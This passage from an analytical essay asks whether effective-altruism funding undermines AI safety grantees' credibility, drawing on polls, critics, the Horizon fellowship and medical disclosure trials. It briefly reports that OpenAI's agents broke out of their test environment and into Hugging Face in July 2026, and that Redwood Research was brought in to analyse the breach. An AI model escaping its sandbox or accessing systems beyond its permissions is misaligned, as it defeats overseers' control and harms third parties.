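Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, applied the same method to the critics. Johnston used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts from X, identified dozens of accounts promoting the backlash, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, including calling EA a "doomer cult" and criticizing METR. All nine had existed before and spiked just after Coxon's resignation. Many of the most active accounts had ties to the White House, the venture capital firm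 Andreessen Horowitz, or industry-backed political groups such as Leading the Future.

This is good evidence that people with a stake in AI companies amplified the attacks. It is weaker evidence of coordination, because independent critics would also have posted at the same time about a resignation that dominated the news. Johnston searched for accounts already promoting the narrative, so the sample can't show what share of all scepticism came from industry. Some loud critics had no known industry ties, and a few were on the left. Johnston also concedes that groups warning about AI are well funded and deserve scrutiny too.

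Both sides spent heavily on the 2026 elections, which makes it hard for either to treat money as disqualifying. In *The AI Factions*, Gage (2026) counts $27.9 million from political committees of the "Tech Right" and $44.4 million from AI safety and AI populist committees combined. Leading the Future received $25 million from each of Andreessen Horowitz's two founders, and another $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman. The $44.4 million is not a measure of EA money, because it includes populist groups with other concerns.

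### Critics on the left

Left-wing writers attacked the movement during the same weeks, though few of them sympathized with the administration. Futrelle (2026) argued in *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, published in The Nation, that the movement's excesses were far worse than the "doomerism" Trump complained of. Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argued in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, published by The New Republic in October, that EA appealed to Silicon Valley's elite because it gave them a justification for hoarding wealth and power. Williams (2026), writing from a pro-safety position in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argued that the movement had a conflict of interest because it had grown too close to AI companies, and that it was too willing to hand the future to AI. Sacks, by contrast, had accused EA-linked groups of holding the American industry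 back.

Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) paid the most attention to grants. Of the roughly $840 million Coefficient Giving granted in 2025, Jacobin counted nearly $490 million for long-term and existential risk, mostly for AI safety, and about $150 million for global health and development. It argued that much of the money pays for conferences, think tanks and fellowships within one small community. On the right, Pirate Wires put the 2025 total for six EA-aligned grantmakers at $1.25 billion.

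Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that global health had received much more funding than AI for many years. That can be true of the whole movement over time even if Jacobin's figures, which cover only its largest AI funder in one year, are also right.

Jacobin's worry about insularity is reasonable. If the same few hundred people make the grants, receive them and review the results, a shared mistake could go uncorrected for a long time. Its argument that AI safety is no longer neglected is less convincing. The magazine cites Anthropic's stock market launch at a value of around $1.5 trillion, but a company's value is weak evidence of how much anyone spends on making AI safe.

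### Did any grantee suffer an official penalty?

None of these reports describes an official inquiry into an EA-funded grantee, or a grantee who lost a government contract or appointment because of the funding. *Congressional Investigations Quarterly* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to inquiries between July and September 2026, highlights Democratic investigations of companies' dealings with the Trump administration, such as donations to the president's library.

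This is only weakly reassuring. The guide is written for corporate lawyers and covers only three months, so it could easily miss trouble at a small non-profit, and it does not cover the 2023 Horizon story. There is also no record when an official quietly stops returning a researcher's calls. The clearest penalty in this period was against a company. White House officials advised against a meeting between Amodei and Trump because, one of them told Curi and Caputo, "Dario's a little too weird".

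### When is a funding link evidence of bias?

A funding link can be a good reason to trust an adviser less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a senator thinks a licensing bill is equally likely to be good or bad. If an adviser with no stake endorses 80% of good bills and 20% of bad ones, an endorsement should raise the senator's confidence that the bill is good from 50% to 80%. A funder who likes regulation might choose an adviser who endorses 90% of good bills and 60% of bad ones. That adviser's endorsement should raise the senator's confidence only to 60%.

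If the adviser endorses 90% of good bills and 90% of bad ones, the endorsement is no evidence either way, and the senator's confidence that the bill is good stays at 50%. It should drop below 50% only if the adviser endorses bad bills more often than good ones. Venkatasubramanian's talk of an agenda comes close to alleging this, but a list of grants can't establish it.

To find out which kind of adviser a senator has, someone would have to compare Horizon's fellows with technology fellows in similar congressional offices who are paid by other groups, such as TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Neither Politico nor the Examiner did this. If Horizon's fellows gave markedly different advice, that would suggest that the funding, or the selection that came with it, mattered. The August 2022 document gives reason to suspect some selection, but the essays by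 dissenting fellows suggest it was far from complete.

A group's funding matters less when people can check its claims for themselves. The companies involved disclosed that OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment in July, so that claim doesn't depend on who pays Guidelight. Whether the government should respond by slowing AI development is a matter of judgement, and it helps to know who funds the organisers when weighing their view. Wang's article is useful for that purpose, but it has no bearing on whether the breakout happened. Johnston's findings are limited in the same way, because Andreessen Horowitz's money doesn't make its case against regulation wrong.

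Raji's broader complaint to Politico still applies even if every fellow is honest. Congress has few technical staff and limited attention, so a donor who pays for a dozen experts on catastrophic risk can change which problems it discusses. Raji wanted more attention to bias, misinformation and privacy. Horizon can reply that its fellows choose their own topics with their hosts, and that some have worked on auditing AI tools for equity. Proving that catastrophic risk is real would not answer Raji, who was asking why one group of donors should have so much say over the agenda.

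In April 2023, Jeff Alstott, a researcher at the think tank RAND, emailed a detailed licensing proposal to members of the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic group, and said that about 40 congressional staffers had seen it. RAND had received $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy that month to study the risks of advanced AI. Alstott asked the recipients to keep the document and its attribution off the public internet. RAND told Politico that the proposal was not yet final and that no funder influences its analysis. Even so, the public could not check the proposal or learn of its author's link to Open Philanthropy, and so could not take that link into account.

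## What evidence is there that grantees lose credibility?

To show that EA money reduces a researcher's credibility, someone would have to find an audience that knows about the money and believes the researcher less because of it. The political attacks don't show this, because an official who denounces a grantee may already have disliked the grantee's conclusions.

### The American public

Few Americans know what effective altruism is, though many say they do. In 2023, the polling company YouGov reported that 22% of 1,000 Americans were familiar with it. Moss (2023), in *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?*, called this exceptionally unlikely to be true. Moss works at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation close to the movement. In its own survey that October, about 16% of adults claimed to have heard of effective altruism, but the estimate fell to 3% after basic checks and to about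 1% after stricter ones.

Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 American adults between February and April 2025. 12% claimed to have heard of effective altruism, but 8% claimed to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had made up. Rethink Priorities asked those who also claimed to understand effective altruism to explain it briefly, and estimated from their answers that only 1–2% of adults really knew the term.

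Among people who knew of EA, 65–70% viewed it positively and 20–28% negatively. Those who had also heard of FTX gave EA an average rating of 4.4, compared with 5.6 among those who hadn't. The scandal may well explain some of this gap, but people who follow technology news closely enough to know both names could dislike EA for other reasons. The comparison also includes only roughly 56 to 112 people (1–2% of 5,600).

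Earlier surveys found little change outside the movement. West (2023), in *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*, reported that about 99% of Americans who knew of EA did not mention FTX. Of 233 university students who had come across EA, 13 brought up FTX or Bankman-Fried when interviewers asked what EA meant or where they had first heard of it. A commenter objected that these questions would miss most people whose opinion had fallen, and wanted to ask about concerns directly. This objection is a good one, because a student could know about the fraud and still truthfully answer that they first heard of EA from a friend.

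The movement's own members reacted much more strongly. In December 2022 Rethink Priorities asked them how satisfied they were with EA. Of the 951 people who gave ratings for before and after FTX's collapse, 43% gave a lower rating for afterwards and 4% gave a higher one. Over 30% of respondents said they had substantially lost trust in EA's leaders or public figures. Many people who fund and review AI safety research belong to this group, but a loss of trust in EA's leaders doesn't show that they trust researchers' results any less.

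Every poll about EA has the same gap. For an EA grant to hurt a researcher's credibility with a member of the public, that person would normally have to know what EA is, dislike it, know that EA money paid for the research, and believe the research less as a result. The 2025 survey covers only the first two conditions. If 1–2% of adults know EA and 20–28% of those dislike it, only about 2 to 6 adults in every thousand meet both. Only 4% had heard of Open Philanthropy, so its name in a paper's acknowledgements probably meant nothing to most readers.

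A grant from FTX's Future Fund is different because it could embarrass a researcher in front of people who have never heard of effective altruism. In the same survey, 16% of respondents had heard of FTX and 20% had heard of Bankman-Fried.

Rethink Priorities isn't a disinterested source. Its *2025 Results, 2026 Plans and Funding Needs* mentions major surveys on attitudes to AI that Open Philanthropy supported. The survey's age is probably a bigger problem. It ended 17 months before the Trump administration's attacks of September 2026, which must have introduced many people to the term "effective altruism". Republicans already viewed the idea less favourably than Democrats did. When the researchers described effective altruism to people who did not know it, 50% of Republicans responded positively, compared with 67% of Democrats.

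A more recent poll is easy to misread as evidence about grantees' credibility. Forlini cited a Politico poll alongside the administration's attacks, and observed that anti-AI sentiment seemed to have grown since the attacks began. In the poll, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), the polling firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online on 13–15 September. Of these, 17% thought the destruction of humanity almost certain, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate.

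The poll was taken when the Defense Department's slogan was just beginning to spread, the week before the White House memo, so it was too early to show whether the campaign had failed. It also measured fear of AI, which people can get from the news or from the heads of AI companies without having any opinion of EA's grantees. The same goes for Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival.

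In a Politico question that bears more directly on credibility, about half of the respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of extinction believe what they say, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. But these leaders run companies, and respondents could consider them sincere but wrong. It would be useful to ask the same people whether they think researchers on philanthropic grants are sincere, and whether they think those researchers are right.

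### Academics

A grantee who wants a university job may care much more about what a hiring committee thinks than what the public thinks. A commenter on West's analysis asked whether anyone planned to survey machine learning researchers or academics in relevant fields. The person who replied knew of no such plan but said they would find the data useful. The commenter suspected that people who know EA from outside might think much worse of it than its members or the general public do. The 2025 survey can't settle that, but it found that people who had attended top-ranked universities were more likely to know about EA than other graduates were.

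Researchers' own accounts mostly describe fears. Some people who avoided the LTFF because of its public reports worried about future jobs, and the student who was returning an FTX grant asked Howcroft for anonymity. Neither account includes a rejected paper or a lost job. Such losses could still be common, since hiring committees rarely explain their decisions and a researcher who turns down EA money has little reason to announce it.

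Academics have published plenty of criticism, but much of it would apply whoever funded the research. A month after FTX's bankruptcy, Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for research on bias in AI, published *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* in Wired (Gebru, 2022). She complained that people were scrutinising EA for the crypto scandal while paying less attention to its influence on AI research. She argued that the movement's ideology was driving the field's agenda and creating a race to spread harmful systems, an objection that doesn't depend on Bankman-Fried's fraud.

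Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, give money a larger role. They describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge, and study how it sustains itself through online forums, career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers and prize competitions. In their account, many Future Fund grants strengthened this community and extended its influence over how outsiders think about AI. They argue that the community's moral convictions have fused with its claims to knowledge, and that people need to understand this to judge those claims.

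One way to separate doubts about money from doubts about ideas is to ask whether a critic who distrusts a paper would believe it if the National Science Foundation, an American government funder, had paid for it. If so, the critic was worried about the money. Gebru presumably would still not believe it. Ahmed and colleagues are harder to classify, because they think the money helped the ideas to spread, but changing the funder of one paper would not change the forums, forecasts and prizes.

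Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that researchers worried about existential risk, by building an intellectual community outside universities, may have given up some of academia's strengths along with its drawbacks. A grantee could address much of this criticism by submitting work to ordinary journals, without changing funder. *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, a handbook chapter, finds that donors focus unusually heavily on technical problems rather than social ones, and notes that they get little useful feedback because the harms they fear may only appear in the future. This is a good reason to question how donors choose topics, but a much weaker reason to doubt a particular result that other researchers can reproduce.

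None of this work measures whether academics believe grantees less, and some of it suggests that the money has helped. Ahmed and colleagues write that the community was "still going strong" after the Future Fund dissolved, and that its influence has persisted despite the criticism. The journal issue containing their paper includes a complaint, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists seem to limit what mainstream computer science publications will print. If that is right, a researcher whose views suit those industrialists might find it easier to publish.

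### Officials and AI companies

West had heard claims that people who work in policy were "unusually spooked" by FTX. West found this plausible, but guessed that effective altruists in policy jobs overestimate how much outsiders care about the movement's troubles. West gave no data to support the claims or the guess.

The later careers of Horizon's fellows are better evidence, and they are evidence against a loss of credibility. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reports that Horizon had placed more than 50 fellows, that every fellow had found a placement, and that everyone who had finished the fellowship had stayed in policy or public service. The page is undated, but it links to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's late 2023 profile and calls Antony Blinken Secretary of State, a post he left in January 2025, so it was probably written after Politico's exposé and well before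 the attacks of 2026. If Politico's story had made Horizon's fellows unemployable, some sign of it should have appeared by then.

But every fellow can find a placement even if many offices distrust the funding. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 offices want a technology fellow and 60 of them would refuse one paid for with EA money. If there are 50 fellows, the other 140 offices can take them all, even though 30% of offices have ruled them out. Horizon also pays the fellows' salaries, which makes the offer attractive even to an office with mild doubts about the donor.

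The jobs that fellows take afterwards are more informative, since Horizon no longer pays their salaries. But Horizon chooses strong applicants who already want to work in policy, and many would probably have found such jobs anyway. "Policy and public service" can also include think tanks that Open Philanthropy funds, where an EA connection is unlikely to hurt. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, was recommending Horizon to donors and had interviewed only some of the fellows. It also acknowledged that it was too early to judge the fellowship's effect on careers.

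AI companies are another audience for grantees' work. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company brought in two outside organisations to analyse the incident. One was Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Because the incident was serious, OpenAI presumably wanted findings that other people would accept. Its choice suggests that it did not see Redwood's funding as disqualifying, or at least that Redwood's expertise mattered more.

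This is one case, and we know of it because the grantee got the work. EA-linked funders have also paid for so much of this field that OpenAI may have had few qualified groups without such ties to choose from. OpenAI's confidence in Redwood also would not reassure someone who thinks safety researchers are already too close to AI companies.

Redwood's critics may soon have a stronger argument about funding. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI complete their planned stock market listings. Stan worries that independent scrutiny of AI companies would then depend on what those companies are worth. A researcher funded by donors who got rich from OpenAI shares has a more obvious conflict of interest when investigating OpenAI than one funded by a fortune made at Facebook.

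### What doctors do when they see who paid

There is better evidence from medicine, where researchers have run experiments on how readers respond to a funder's name. Drug companies pay for many trials of their own products, and those trials reach positive conclusions more often than trials with other funding, so doctors have a sound reason to be wary.

In an experiment, Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) found that mentioning industry funding in a trial's abstract made physicians judge the trial more harshly, regardless of its quality. Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014) noted in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* that most such studies had used a handful of abstracts about hypothetical trials. They wanted to test the effect with a larger sample of real abstracts.

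Researchers took 75 abstracts of industry-funded drug trials, all with favourable conclusions, and removed the names of the drugs and authors. They made three versions of each: one with no mention of funding, one naming the company that funded the trial, and one that also listed the authors' financial ties to it. A computer assigned each of 354 French general practitioners one version of one abstract. The doctors rated their confidence in its conclusion from 0 to 10 without knowing what the experiment was testing.

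Naming the funder made almost no difference to average confidence, which was 0.2 points higher than with no disclosure (95% confidence interval (CI) 0.6 lower to 1.0 higher). When the abstract also listed the authors' ties, confidence was 0.4 points lower than with no disclosure (95% CI 1.3 lower to 0.4 higher). Both differences could easily be chance. The researchers designed the trial to detect a large effect, half a standard deviation, so it can't exclude a small one. The funding line alone probably didn't lower confidence by a whole point, but listing the authors' personal ties as well could have.

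*The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, a 2019 experiment with Dutch psychiatrists, used an abstract about a fictitious antipsychotic drug. Disclosing industry funding did not change how reliable or relevant the psychiatrists found the results, and the researchers remarked that this fit poorly with the psychiatrists' attitudes towards drug companies. If psychiatrists can distrust an industry and still rate its trial like any other, we can't infer how much people discount a grantee's paper from a poll showing that they dislike effective altruism.

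The size of these effects is probably different for philanthropic money. A drug company profits when doctors believe its trial, while Coefficient Giving has no product to sell, though it does have a view of which risks matter most. Doctors also know what a drug company is, whereas most people had never heard of Open Philanthropy, which suggests a smaller effect for AI policy than for medicine. But a trial abstract gives readers numbers to judge, while readers of a policy brief often have to trust the author's judgement, so the funder's name can matter more. That suggests a larger effect for AI policy.

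### A test for AI policy briefs

The same method could isolate the effect of EA money. Researchers would randomly assign readers to versions of one brief, for example on whether AI companies should report serious incidents, that differ only in the funding line. One version would name no funder, another the National Science Foundation and a third Coefficient Giving. A fourth would name Coefficient Giving and add that it has close ties to effective altruism. If readers lose confidence only in the fourth version, the stated link to effective altruism is causing the damage, and a grantee whose readers don't recognise the funder has little to fear. Ideally the brief would really have several funders, so that the researchers could vary which one they name without lying to anyone.

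Researchers would also need to vary the brief. Half of the readers could get one about AI systems escaping human control, and half one about bias in hiring software. If readers rate the first brief lower whichever funder is named, they are objecting to the idea. If they rate it lower still when the EA label appears, the money or the movement is adding to the doubt. A version with a deliberate reasoning error would show whether readers who see the label check the argument more carefully or just trust it less.

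After reading the brief, people would rate their confidence in its conclusion and say whether they would meet the author. The researchers would then ask them what they think of effective altruism and whether they remember who funded the brief. Asking these questions earlier would reveal the study's purpose.

The main difficulty is finding enough of the right readers. Buffel du Vaure and colleagues needed 118 people per version to look for an effect of 0.5 standard deviations. The number needed rises with the inverse square of the effect, so looking for an effect of 0.2 standard deviations as reliably would take 118 × (0.5 ÷ 0.2)², or about 740 people per version. Four versions of a single brief would need nearly 3,000. A polling company could find that many members of the public within days, but probably fewer than 3,000 congressional staff work on AI.

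For a small audience like that, each person could read several briefs on different subjects, with the funders shuffled among them. This needs far fewer people because it compares ratings by the same reader, but some readers would notice the funding line changing and guess the purpose.
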